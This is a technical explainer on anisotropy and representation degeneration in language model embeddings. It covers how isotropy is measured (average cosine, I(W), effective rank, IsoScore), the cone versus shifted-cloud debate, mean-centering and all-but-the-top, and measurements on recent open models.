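# Anisotropy and representation degeneration in language model embeddings

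## What does it mean that embeddings point in similar directions?

A language model represents each token (a word or a piece of a word) as a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. In many trained models, these vectors point in similar directions, so the angle between two of them is small even when the tokens are unrelated. This uneven spread over directions is called anisotropy, and an even spread around the origin (the point where every coordinate is zero) is called isotropy. *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term representation degeneration for the drift of learned token embeddings into a narrow range of directions during training. Researchers became interested in both because a small angle between two word vectors is normally treated as a sign that the words are related,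 and because crowded vectors seemed to waste the space available to the model.

### From a token to a prediction

Suppose a language model has to predict the token that follows "A panda dog". A tokenizer first replaces each piece of the text with its index in a fixed vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries for GPT-2. The model has a matrix with one vector per entry, and the vector at the index of "dog" is that token's input embedding. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes this step as a lookup that does not depend on the neighbouring words. Many models then add a second vector for the token's position in the text.

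The layers come next. In the account that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give of the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), every layer adds two things to the vector it receives. Its attention block adds a weighted mixture of information from the same and earlier positions. Its feed-forward block adds a quantity that depends only on the vector at that one position. For layer ℓ:

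h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

The running total h is the hidden state. Layers only add to h, so a vector that an early layer adds at every position stays in all later hidden states unless some layer cancels it. Unlike the input embedding, the hidden state also depends on context. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) gives the example of "dog" in "A panda dog is running on the road" and "A dog is trying to ...". A model starts with the same vector for "dog" in both sentences and ends with two different ones.

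Layer normalization keeps the coordinates of each vector in a workable range. It subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each coordinate. Many newer models use RMSNorm, a simpler variant that leaves out the subtraction. The mean in layer normalization is a single number, the average of one vector's coordinates, while the mean that matters for anisotropy is a vector, the average of a whole set of vectors.

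After the last layer and one more normalization, the model compares the final hidden state h with a second matrix. This matrix has one row for each token i in the vocabulary, the output embedding e(i). Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, set out the rest in three short equations:

- score: l(i) = e(i) · h
- probability: p(i) = exp(l(i)) / Σ exp(l(j)), with the sum over all tokens j
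- loss: L = −log p(t), where t is the token that actually came next

The score, or logit, is the dot product of the two vectors, which is computed by multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities by making them all positive and scaling them to sum to one. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives the right token a high probability. Training adjusts the numbers in the model, including the embeddings, to lower the average loss over a very large amount of text.

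An example with two-dimensional vectors and three tokens shows the arithmetic. Let h be (2, 1), and let the output embeddings be (1, 1) for "is", (1, 0) for "was" and (−1, 1) for "road". The scores are 3, 2 and −1, which softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The actual next token is "is", so the loss is −log 0.72, or about 0.33.

### Angles and the origin

The usual measure of whether two vectors point the same way is cosine similarity, the dot product divided by both lengths:

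cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In an isotropic set, the cosines of randomly chosen pairs average zero, and with many dimensions each cosine is usually close to zero too. In 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2, the cosine of two random directions is typically within about 0.04 of zero. An average of 0.5 over unrelated tokens is therefore much higher than random directions would produce.

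Anisotropy changes what a given cosine similarity means. Ethayarajh gives the example of a word whose vectors in different sentences have a cosine of 0.95 with each other. In an isotropic space, this would mean that context hardly changes the word's vector. But if any two random words have a cosine of 0.99, then two uses of the same word are less similar than two random words, so context changes the vector a good deal.

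Cosine measures angles from the origin, so adding the same vector to every embedding can change the cosines between them. In the toy case, adding (3, 0) to all three output embeddings gives (4, 1), (4, 0) and (2, 1). The pairwise cosines go from 0.71, 0 and −0.71, which average zero, to 0.97, 0.98 and 0.89, which average about 0.95. The embeddings, which were well spread, now lie in a narrow cone. The predictions do not change, because every score rises by 6 and softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

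Stollenwerk and colleagues state as a general rule that subtracting the mean output embedding from every output embedding leaves all probabilities and the loss unchanged. Output embeddings can therefore have a high average cosine whether the model predicts well or badly. The rule does not show how the mean embedding affects training in practice, and it does not apply to vectors that a layer takes as input, because shifting those changes everything the later layers compute.

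### Three sets of vectors

"Embedding" is a loose word in this literature, and papers apply it to three different things:

- Input embeddings, one fixed vector per vocabulary entry, which the model looks up before any layer acts.
- Hidden states, one vector per layer for each occurrence of a token in a text. A model with twelve layers has twelve such sets.
- Output embeddings, one fixed vector per vocabulary entry, which the model uses only to score that entry as the next token.

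A finding about one of these need not hold for another. The main source of confusion is weight tying, the use of a single matrix for both input and output embeddings. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016) recommended it after tests on recurrent networks, which preceded transformers. In the paper's large model on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, tying cut the parameters from 66 to 51 million and lowered test perplexity from 78.4 to 74.3. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower is better.) GPT-2 and Google's BERT (2018) both used weight tying, so much of the early work on anisotropy concerns a matrix that serves as both input and output embeddings.

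When a model keeps its input and output embedding matrices separate, they come out quite different. Press and Wolf ranked pairs of words by cosine distance in each matrix and measured how well the rankings agreed. In the large recurrent model, the correlation between input and output embeddings was only 0.16. The tied matrix agreed much better with the separate output matrix (0.77) than with the separate input matrix (0.45). Press and Wolf's explanation is that, at each position in the training text, only the current word's row changes in a separate input matrix, while every row changes in a separate output matrix. A tied matrix receives both kinds of update, so at each position nearly all of its rows are updated only from the output side.

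Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found the same pattern in transformers. They compared a tied and an untied release of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Because separate training runs produce different coordinate systems, they fitted the best linear map from one matrix to the other before taking the cosine between each token's two vectors. The tied matrix had an average cosine of 0.719 with the untied output matrix and 0.525 with the untied input matrix. The two runs used different versions of the training data, so tying was not the only difference, but a second pair, GPT-Neo and Pythia, gave the same ordering (0.637 against 0.507). It seems fair to read results on tied matrices as mostly about output embeddings.

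Tying is now used mostly in small models, where it saves the largest share of parameters. The embedding matrices hold over 73% of all parameters in the 70-million-parameter Pythia, but about 9% in the 2.8-billion version. Alibaba's Qwen3 family ties the two matrices in models of up to 4 billion parameters and separates them from 8 billion. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among the models that tie, and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 among those that do not. Measurements made on a tied matrix in 2019 may therefore not describe either matrix of a large model today.

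### Repetitive text is a separate problem

"Degeneration" also has a second meaning. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, use it for generated text that falls into dull loops, and show a GPT-2 model repeating that "the Army was not aware of the Army's role in the conflict". Readers can detect this kind of degeneration from the output alone, whereas representation degeneration is a property of the model's weights and is present even when the model generates no text.

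Li and colleagues report that Su and co-workers attributed repetitive loops in generated text to high similarity between token representations, and trained models to keep those representations apart. Other researchers attributed the loops to always picking the most probable continuation, or to the training objective. Li and colleagues attributed them to repetition in the training data. They sorted training texts by how repetitive they were, trained a separate GPT-2 on each portion, and found that more repetitive portions produced more repetitive models. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on a set of instructions with little repetition cut the share of repeated two-word sequences in its output from 48% to 15%, while fine-tuning it on a more repetitive set raised the share to 54%. Because training data strongly affects the loops, eliminating them is not by itself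 evidence that the geometry of the representations has changed.

### Where the observation came from

The first reports concerned static word vectors, which give each word one vector regardless of context. In *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, Mimno and Thompson (2017) examined the method behind word2vec, which trains a word vector and a context vector for each word. Each training step pulls a word vector towards the context vector of a nearby word and pushes it away from the context vectors of several randomly drawn words, called negative samples. Early in training, each push is about as strong as the pull, so together they outweigh it. The word vectors ended up in a narrow cone, with the context vectors pointing the opposite way, and they became more concentrated as Mimno and Thompson raised the number of negative samples from 1 to 15. Vectors from GloVe, which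 does not use negative sampling, were not concentrated in this way.

In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found a milder but more widespread effect. In every set of word vectors they tested, including GloVe, the vectors shared a common component, their mean, whose length was between a sixth and a half of the average vector length. Subtracting the mean did not make the sets isotropic, because much of what remained lay along about ten of 300 directions. When they removed both the mean and the two or three strongest directions, cosine similarities matched human ratings of word similarity more closely in 13 of 14 comparisons.

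Two 2019 papers extended this research to neural language models. Gao and colleagues described a narrow cone in the tied embedding matrix of a translation model, and Ethayarajh described one in the hidden states of BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older recurrent model. Gao and colleagues used word2vec as their example of well-spread vectors, which is in tension with both 2017 papers.

Later explanations differ partly in which vectors they address. Three concern the output side of the model. Gao and colleagues attribute the problem to rare tokens. Each training step pushes the output embedding of every token except the correct one away from the current hidden state, and a rare token is seldom the correct one, so it receives little else. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, reply that these pushes and the pull on the correct token add up to zero, and that the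 common shift arises because Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales each token's update separately. According to the softmax bottleneck account, the hidden size limits the rank of the table of scores a model can produce, and a model too narrow for its task ends up with degenerate vectors at its output.

Two more explanations concern hidden states. One is that a few outlier dimensions, coordinates with extremely large values, dominate the cosine, so vectors look similar even when they differ in every other dimension. The other is that self-attention itself makes hidden states point in similar directions, regardless of token frequency. Ethayarajh had already suspected that anisotropy was a by-product of putting words in context.

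## How is anisotropy measured, and when do the measures disagree?

Researchers have measured anisotropy with at least five formulas. The same vectors can be perfectly isotropic under one formula and extremely anisotropic under another, so two papers can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Each formula takes a set W of N vectors v(1), …, v(N), each with d coordinates. These vectors may be a model's token embeddings or a sample of its hidden states.

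### Average cosine

The average cosine A is the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of different vectors:

A = Σ cos(v(i), v(j)) / (N(N − 1)), with the sum over all i ≠ j

Most papers estimate it from a random sample of pairs, but there is a shortcut that uses every vector. Divide each vector by its length, so that only its direction remains, and let ū be the mean of these unit vectors. Multiplying out the squared length of ū gives N products of a unit vector with itself, each equal to 1, and N(N − 1) cosines between different vectors. Therefore:

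‖ū‖² = A + (1 − A)/N

With 50,000 vectors, the last term is at most about 0.00002, so the average cosine is practically the squared length of the mean unit vector. The average cosine therefore detects only a direction that the vectors share. If all the vectors lay on a single line through the origin, with half pointing each way, their average cosine would be about 0.

Suppose vectors have 768 coordinates that vary independently around zero with variance 1, and the same shift of length 20 is added to every vector. The dot product of two different vectors averages 20² = 400, because the shift is all they share. The squared length of a vector averages 400 + 768 = 1168. The average cosine is therefore about 400/1168, or 0.34, even though the vectors vary equally in every direction around their mean.

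The average cosine is 0.34 whether the shift is spread over all coordinates, at 0.72 in each, or sits in a single coordinate with the value 20. Centering lowers the average cosine to about 0 in both cases. Deleting one coordinate also lowers it to about 0 if that coordinate holds the whole shift, but leaves it at 0.34 if the shift is spread out.

### The partition function

A second measure comes from a theory of word vectors. In the model of Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, a vector c represents what a text is currently about and drifts slowly as the text goes on. Each word i appears with a probability proportional to exp(c · v(i)). The partition function is the sum that turns these numbers into probabilities, like the denominator of the softmax:

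Z(c) = Σ exp(c · v(i))

Arora and colleagues proved that if the directions of the word vectors are evenly spread, Z(c) is nearly the same for almost every c. They checked this on Wikipedia-trained vectors for 68,430 words. Across 1,000 random directions, Z(c) was mostly within 10% of its mean.

Mu and Viswanath turned the idea into a score, with c restricted to vectors of length 1:

I(W) = min Z(c) / max Z(c)

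A value of 1 means the vectors are isotropic. No formula gives the exact minimum and maximum of Z, so Z was evaluated only at the eigenvectors of WᵀW. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each.

I(W) fixes the length of c at 1, which makes the score depend on the length of the embeddings. In the original model only the dot product matters, so doubling every word vector and halving c changes nothing. Arora and colleagues therefore set the length of c to 4 divided by the average length of the word vectors. In the 768-coordinate example, Z is e²⁰ times larger along the shift than across it (or smaller by the same factor, if the eigenvector points the other way), so I(W) is about 0.000000002. Dividing every vector by 20 raises I(W) to e⁻¹, or 0.37, without changing any cosine.

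This dependence probably distorted a published comparison. Mu and Viswanath reported an I(W) of 0.7 for word2vec and 0.065 for GloVe, which makes GloVe look far more anisotropic. But the length of the mean vector was 0.34 of the average vector length in word2vec and 0.38 in GloVe, so the two sets were shifted to a similar degree. The GloVe vectors were about four times as long. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) still describe I(W) as independent of magnitude, which contradicts the formula they give for it. Among their 108 small models, I(W) varied mainly with weight decay, a training setting that keeps the weights small, as expected of a measure that depends on length.

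I(W) also tests different directions from the original experiment. In hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given shift, so a test on random directions barely detects the shift. Mu and Viswanath found that the RAND-WALK vectors had an average length of 2.27 and a mean vector of length 0.70. For a random c of the length that Arora and colleagues used, the dot product with this mean is typically about 0.07 in either direction, which changes Z by only 7%. The vectors could therefore pass the original test despite their common component. I(W) does detect the shift, because one of the eigenvectors is normally close to the mean's direction when the mean is long. For short vectors with mean μ, Mu and Viswanath's first-order approximation is I(W) ≈ (1 − ‖μ‖)/(1 + ‖μ‖), which depends only on the length of the mean.

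### Singular values

Other measures start from the singular values of the matrix, σ(1) ≥ σ(2) ≥ … ≥ σ(d). The square of each is the total squared length of the vectors along one of the perpendicular directions just described. The simplest summary is the share that falls on the first direction:

share = σ(1)² / Σ σ(k)²

Papers often call this a share of variance, which is accurate only after centering, because variance is measured from the mean. Without centering, the first direction may be little more than the direction of the mean. In the example, the first direction is that of the shift, and its share is 401/1168, or 0.34, almost exactly the average cosine. After centering, the share is 1/768.

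Effective rank uses all the singular values. Kulkarni and colleagues, who take the definition from a 2007 paper by Roy and Vetterli, give it as:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p(k) log p(k)), where p(k) = σ(k) / Σ σ(j)

The sum in the exponent is the entropy of the normalized singular values. The result is d if all singular values are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero. Dividing the result by d makes models of different widths comparable.

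Effective rank is much less sensitive to a single strong direction than the other measures, so it can be high even when the embeddings share a substantial common component. In the example, before centering, it is about 729 out of 768, or 95% of the maximum, while the average cosine is 0.34. The formula uses singular values rather than their squares, so the first direction counts only 20 times as much as each of the other 767. Using squared singular values instead would give about 149.

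### IsoScore

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) argued in *IsoScore* that none of the existing measures was adequate. They define a distribution as isotropic if its covariance matrix is proportional to the identity matrix, meaning that the variance around the mean is the same in every direction. This definition does not depend on where the mean lies.

Their score first rotates the data onto its principal axes, the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, so that the coordinates are no longer correlated. It then takes the variances λ(1), …, λ(d) along these axes, rescales the list to a standard length and calculates its distance from a list of ones. The last steps convert this distance to a scale from 0 to 1. The published formula is long, but it simplifies to:

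IsoScore = (k − 1) / (d − 1), where k = (Σ λ(i))² / Σ λ(i)²

Here k is roughly the number of directions the data uses. If three of nine directions have equal variance and the others have none, k is 3 and the score is 0.25. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh, 2024) describes the same calculation in terms of the angle between the list of variances and a list of ones. The squared cosine of that angle is k/d.

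Rudman and colleagues set six tests for a measure of isotropy. The score should not change when the mean shifts, when all variances grow by the same factor, or when the data is rotated. It should fall towards 0 as one variance outgrows the rest, rise in proportion to the number of directions in use, and not be distorted by a small, unusual part of the data. By their count, IsoScore passes all six tests, the share of variance passes three, I(W) passes two, and average cosine passes one. The share of variance also requires the user to choose how many directions to include.

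The objection to average cosine holds when the data varies more in some directions than in others. Rudman and colleagues drew points in two dimensions around the origin, with a variance of 1 along one axis and 1, 3 or 75 along the other. The average cosine was about 0 each time, which would suggest perfect isotropy. But k fell from 2.00 to 1.61 and then 1.03, so in the last case the points lay almost on a line.

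Other failures on their list are less damaging. Average cosine and I(W) fail the first test because they respond to the mean, which is a fault only if isotropy is defined to exclude the mean. The mean is a large part of why unrelated tokens have a high cosine similarity. Average cosine also ought to pass the second test, because multiplying centered data by a constant changes no cosine.

The rotation test result for I(W) is also doubtful. The reported score rose from 0.445 to about 0.67 when the data was rotated by 120 or 240 degrees. But the eigenvectors rotate with the data, so every dot product in Z should stay the same. For the distribution apparently used, the definition gives about 0.45 at every angle. The change probably came from how the score was computed.

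IsoScore gave a different picture of hidden states than average cosine had. Rudman and colleagues computed it for hidden states from GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Every score was below 0.18, which corresponds to using fewer than 140 of the 768 dimensions, and scores did not fall significantly in deeper layers. They concluded that hidden states use even fewer dimensions than earlier researchers had thought, but need not form a narrow cone.

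Vectors can have a high IsoScore and still form distinct clusters. For example, eight tight clusters of equal size at the corners of a cube have the same variance along all three axes and an IsoScore of 1. This is a counterexample to the claim by Mickus and colleagues that isotropy is incompatible with well-separated clusters. Their experiment does show that training for some classification tasks reduces isotropy. They adjusted sentence and word embeddings over 1,000 steps so that a linear classifier could sort them into categories. IsoScore fell as the clusters became clearer, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98 on four datasets.

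### The same vectors under five measures

The table below gives the five measures for the shifted cloud, the same cloud after centering, and a third cloud that is centered but stretched, with a variance of 401 in one direction and 1 in each of the others. The values are for a very large number of vectors.

| Measure | Round cloud with a shift of 20 | Same cloud, centered | Centered cloud, stretched |
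|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of the first direction | 0.34 | 0.001 | 0.34 |
| Effective rank (maximum 768) | 729 | 768 | 729 |
| I(W) | near 0 | 1 | near 0 |
| IsoScore | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Average cosine and IsoScore give opposite results for both the shifted cloud and the stretched cloud. Without centering, the singular values cannot distinguish the two clouds, because the total squared length along any given direction is the same for both. Centering removes the anisotropy of the shifted cloud but leaves the stretched cloud unchanged.

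None of the five measures distinguishes a shift spread over all coordinates from a shift in one, because rotating the cloud turns one into the other without changing any of the measures. Telling them apart requires looking at individual coordinates, for instance by deleting them one at a time. The difference matters in a transformer because layer normalization applies a separate learned scale to each coordinate. GPT-2 seems closer to having a shift in one coordinate, since Rudman and colleagues found coordinates between −32 and 198 in the mean vector of its embeddings on WikiText-2.

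### Mean and variance in hidden states

The numbers 400, 768 and 1168 in the example illustrate a general identity, which Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, applied to hidden states. For any set of vectors:

Q = M + V

Q is the mean squared length of the embedding vectors, M is the squared length of their mean, and V is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. If the vectors all have about the same length, their average cosine is approximately M/Q. If Q stays the same, a longer mean therefore implies a higher average cosine and a smaller V.

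Yamagiwa and Shimodaira calculated the three quantities separately for each token, using about 12 million hidden states from 739,106 sentences of fiction. In the sixth layer of BERT, "once" and "winked" had nearly the same Q, at 494 and 486. But M was 240 for "once" and 405 for "winked", so their variances (Q − M) were 254 and 81. The average cosine between two uses of the same word was therefore roughly 0.49 for "once" and 0.83 for "winked".

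The same trade-off held across tokens in the middle layers of BERT and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. A line fitted to V against M had a slope close to −1, and in the large version of RoBERTa it explained 99.9% of the variation. In GPT-2 the slope was only about −0.2, and the line explained around half of the variation.

Layer normalization probably explains the difference. BERT and RoBERTa normalize at the end of each layer, so their hidden states have similar lengths. Q therefore hardly varies between tokens, and by the identity, M and V must trade off almost exactly. GPT-2 normalizes before each block and leaves the residual stream unnormalized, so Q can vary more. The strong relation in BERT thus follows mostly from the identity, and the length of a token's mean vector does not determine its variance in transformers generally.

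The identity also applies to the hidden states of all tokens together. V is then the sum of the variance among uses of the same token and the variance among the tokens' mean vectors. An average cosine cannot show which of the two has shrunk.

### What a report of anisotropy must state

An anisotropy figure is hard to interpret unless it is clear which vectors were measured. Input embeddings, output embeddings and hidden states can differ greatly in anisotropy within one model. For hidden states, the figure also depends on the layer and on whether the vectors are taken before or after a normalization step.

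They also need to specify which tokens they sampled. Samples of running text consist mostly of common tokens, while samples of vocabulary entries consist mostly of rare ones. In the middle layer of BERT, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found that M falls and V rises as tokens become more frequent, so the two kinds of sample have different geometries. The choice of tokens may also explain why Rudman and colleagues found much lower average cosines than earlier papers. They attributed the difference to sampling noise, since the earlier papers had used as few as 1,000 pairs and they used 250,000. But cosines lie between −1 and 1, so with 1,000 independent pairs the standard error of the average is at most about 0.03, which is too small to explain a large discrepancy.

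The number of vectors matters more for IsoScore, which estimates the variance in every direction. A sample from a perfectly isotropic distribution in 768 dimensions scores about 0.5 if it contains 768 vectors, and about 0.99 if it contains 100 times as many.

Readers need to know whether the vectors were centered first, because centering can determine the result, as it does for the shifted cloud. They also need the measure's exact definition, because conventions vary. Rudman and colleagues report 1 minus the absolute average cosine, so 0 means extreme anisotropy, while most papers report the average cosine, where 0 means isotropy. For I(W), readers also need the typical length of the vectors.

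## Do token embeddings fill a narrow cone or a cloud shifted from the origin?

A narrow cone and a cloud shifted from the origin can produce the same average cosine. If embeddings crowd into a narrow cone because they hardly differ from one another, the model has lost some of its ability to distinguish tokens. If they form a broad cloud centred away from the origin, they may differ as much as they would in a centred cloud, and subtracting the mean reveals those differences. Gao and colleagues concluded in 2019 that they had found a cone. Later measurements on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 fit a shifted cloud better, though the cloud is wider in some directions than in others. In most large open models of 2025 and 2026, the input embeddings are barely shifted from the origin.

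### The picture from 2019

Gao and colleagues trained a standard transformer to translate English into German and examined its tied embedding matrix, which had about 37,000 tokens with 512 coordinates each. They plotted every embedding along the matrix's top two singular directions, which they computed without centering the matrix first. The points formed a narrow wedge on one side of the origin. Almost every pair of embeddings had a positive cosine, and a recurrent translation model gave similar results.

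They compared this plot with plots of word2vec vectors and of the final layer of a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. In both, the vectors lay all around the origin. The digit network is a weak comparison because it has only ten output vectors, one per digit, and no rare classes. Word2vec is also an imperfect comparison because its vectors share a common component.

A cloud shifted from the origin can produce both the wedge and the positive cosines without filling a narrow cone. For example, if a round cloud in 512 dimensions has variance 1 in every direction and is shifted by 10, the average cosine is 100/612, or 0.16, so two vectors are typically about 81 degrees apart. Yet well over 99.9% of pairs have a positive cosine, because in so many dimensions the cosines stay close to their average. The plot is even more misleading because its horizontal axis is the direction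 of the shift. The points are centered at 10 on that axis and at 0 on the vertical axis, with a standard deviation of 1 on each. Nearly all of them therefore appear within about 12 degrees of the horizontal axis, forming a thin wedge.

### A sphere away from the origin

A 2021 analysis of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 made this objection with a toy example. It sampled points from two spheres, one centred on the origin and one moved away from it, and compared their singular values. Gao and colleagues had relied partly on singular values, which fell quickly from the first to the rest in their matrix. But a shift produces the same fall. For a round cloud with variance s² in every direction and a shift of length m, the ratio of the first singular value to the second is:

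σ(1) / σ(2) = √(1 + m²/s²)

Points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions have a variance of 1/3 in each direction. When the sphere is centred at the origin, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the matrix of points is 1. Moving the centre 3 units away raises the ratio to √28, or about 5.3, and puts every point within 20 degrees of the line from the origin to the centre. The sphere's shape has not changed, and subtracting the mean of the points brings the ratio back to 1.

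A shift from the origin enlarges only one singular value, but Gao and colleagues found that the first two singular values of their 2019 embedding matrix were both much larger than the others. A shift alone does not explain this result. The embeddings probably also varied strongly along at least one direction other than that of the mean.

### What centering changes

The 2021 analysis then computed I(W) for eight embedding matrices before subtracting the mean, after subtracting it, and after also removing the strongest remaining directions. The third column below is an addition, explained after the table.

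| Model | Length of the mean | exp(−length) | I(W), original | I(W), centered | I(W), strongest directions also removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base-uncased | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| BERT-base-cased | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.996 |
| BERT-large-uncased | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.97 | 0.997 |
| BERT-large-cased | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.995 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.959 |
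| RoBERTa-large | 2.53 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.956 |
| GPT-2, 12 layers | 2.05 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.91 | 0.969 |
| GPT-2, 24 layers | 2.04 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.981 |

Centering alone brings most of the scores close to 1, which the analysis took as evidence that the embeddings drift together in one direction and do not degenerate into a cone. The average cosines also support this reading. RoBERTa-large's was 0.33, an angle of about 71 degrees. The highest of the eight is probably BERT-base-uncased's, at about 0.45, since the length of its mean embedding is 0.67 times the average length of its embeddings. Two typical tokens in that model are still more than 60 degrees apart, despite the strong common component.

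As in the earlier example of a shifted cloud, the original I(W) should be close to exp(−‖μ‖), where μ is the mean vector. This holds for seven of the eight models. The original score therefore gives little information beyond the length of the mean, and it has to rise once the mean is removed. The exception is the 24-layer GPT-2, whose reported score of 0.52 does not fit a mean of length 2.04, so one of those two figures is probably wrong.

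A centered score of 0.98 does not show that the remaining cloud is round, either. Mu and Viswanath give a second-order approximation of I(W), which for centered vectors becomes:

I(W) ≈ (1 + λ(min)/2) / (1 + λ(max)/2)

Here λ(min) and λ(max) are the smallest and largest variances along any direction. For BERT-base-uncased, a score of 0.98 implies a largest variance of about 0.04. The total variance is about 1.1 across 768 dimensions, an average of 0.0014 per dimension, so the largest variance is nearly 30 times the average. The same estimate gives a factor of about 13 for the 12-layer GPT-2, although its centered score is lower, at 0.91. BERT scores higher mainly because its vectors are shorter.

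In plots of the centered embeddings, tokens of similar frequency still cluster together, which accounts for some of the remaining unevenness. Subtracting the same mean from every vector cannot change this, because it does not affect the distance between frequent and rare tokens.

### All-but-the-top

Mu and Viswanath's method for word vectors, all-but-the-top, deals with this remainder. It has three steps:

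1. Subtract the mean μ from every vector v, which gives ṽ = v − μ.
2. Find the principal axes u(1), u(2), … of the centered vectors, in order of decreasing variance.
3. Remove from each vector its part along the first D axes.

The published formula is:

v′ = ṽ − Σ (u(i) · v) u(i), with the sum over i = 1, …, D

"All-but-the-Top" recommends setting D, the number of directions removed, to about one hundredth of the number of dimensions. It uses 3 for word2vec and 2 for GloVe, both with 300 dimensions. Removing the strongest directions reverses the usual practice in noise reduction, which keeps them and discards the weakest. The paper argues that the strongest directions carry little meaning, because a word's position along the first two visibly depends on its frequency. After the procedure, the isotropy measure I(W) rose from 0.7 to 0.95 for word2vec and from 0.065 to 0.6 for GloVe.

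The formula has a small flaw in that it multiplies u(i) by the original vector v instead of the centered one. It therefore subtracts the mean's part along each removed direction again after step 1, which leaves every vector with the same small offset. Using the centered vector in both places worked better in the 2021 analysis. With 8 directions removed from the 768-dimensional models and 11 from the 1,024-dimensional ones, all eight scores exceeded 0.95.

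Mu and Viswanath's theory had also included something close to a shifted cloud. They showed that the main results of the RAND-WALK model still hold approximately if the word vectors spread evenly around a point other than the origin, as long as that point's distance from the origin is small compared with the average vector length.

### Clusters in the hidden states

A single centre may not be enough to describe hidden states. Cai and colleagues argued in 2021 that hidden states are anisotropic as a whole but isotropic within clusters. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) repeats their test on sentence embeddings of invoices. It groups the embeddings, subtracts each group's mean, and measures similarity again. Within the groups, the embeddings were almost perfectly isotropic, whether the groups came from the invoices' accounting labels or from k-means, an algorithm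 that groups nearby vectors. The paper attributes this agreement to nearly every vendor mapping to a single accounting label, so both groupings separate the embeddings along nearly the same directions.

There is a simpler explanation. If N vectors have a mean of zero, their dot products must nearly cancel:

Σ v(i) · v(j) = −Σ ‖v(i)‖², with the first sum over all i ≠ j

Subtracting a group's mean from its N vectors makes the average dot product between two different vectors equal to −1/(N − 1) times their mean squared length, which is almost zero in a large group. The average cosine is also close to zero unless a vector's length depends strongly on its direction. Subtracting group means will therefore make almost any grouping, even a random one, look isotropic by this measure. The test supports the claim that much of the similarity comes from group means, but it cannot show that the variation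 inside a group is spread evenly across directions.

Other evidence suggests that the cloud is uneven. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) found dominant directions inside individual clusters, which sometimes differed between clusters, so centering the clusters is not enough to make them isotropic. Earlier research had found such clusters for word types such as verbs and punctuation, for kinds of names, and for separate senses of a word. Applying all-but-the-top to each cluster separately made the space more isotropic than applying it once globally, even with fewer directions removed. Rudman and colleagues also dispute that a zero mean restores isotropy, but this follows from the definition of IsoScore, which ignores the mean.

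The better-supported description of hidden states is a set of clusters, each with its own centre and its own elongated shape.

### Current open models

In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) measured the cosines between input embeddings in 45 open models and reported the mean plus two standard deviations for each model. This figure is higher than the mean and also rises when the cosines are more spread out. It is below 0.1 in 31 of the models, including DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the larger Qwen 3 models. It is above 0.2 in the other 14, nearly all of which use weight tying.

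Vector width does not explain the split. Among the models with 2,048 dimensions, the figure is 0.28 for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.21 for Qwen 2.5 3B, but only 0.06 for TinyLlama and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. Tying does not fully explain it either, because some tied Gemma models are in the low group. The figure is 0.07 for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 but 0.999 for the first Gemma 7B, which Guha does not explain.

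*Kronecker Embeddings* compares six models and describes GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as about 60 times more anisotropic than the next. This factor comes from the lengths of the mean vectors, 21.99 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B. The comparison leaves out SmolLM2-135M, whose mean vector has a length of 2.18 and would reduce the factor to about 10. The length of the mean also grows with the scale of the embeddings, so a longer mean does not imply a narrower set of directions. By average cosine, which the paper also reports, GPT-OSS-120B is only the fourth most anisotropic of the six.

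| Model | Length of the mean | Average cosine | Guha's figure | Implied standard deviation | Standard deviation for a round cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.99 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.019 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 2.18 | 0.45 | – | – | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.022 |
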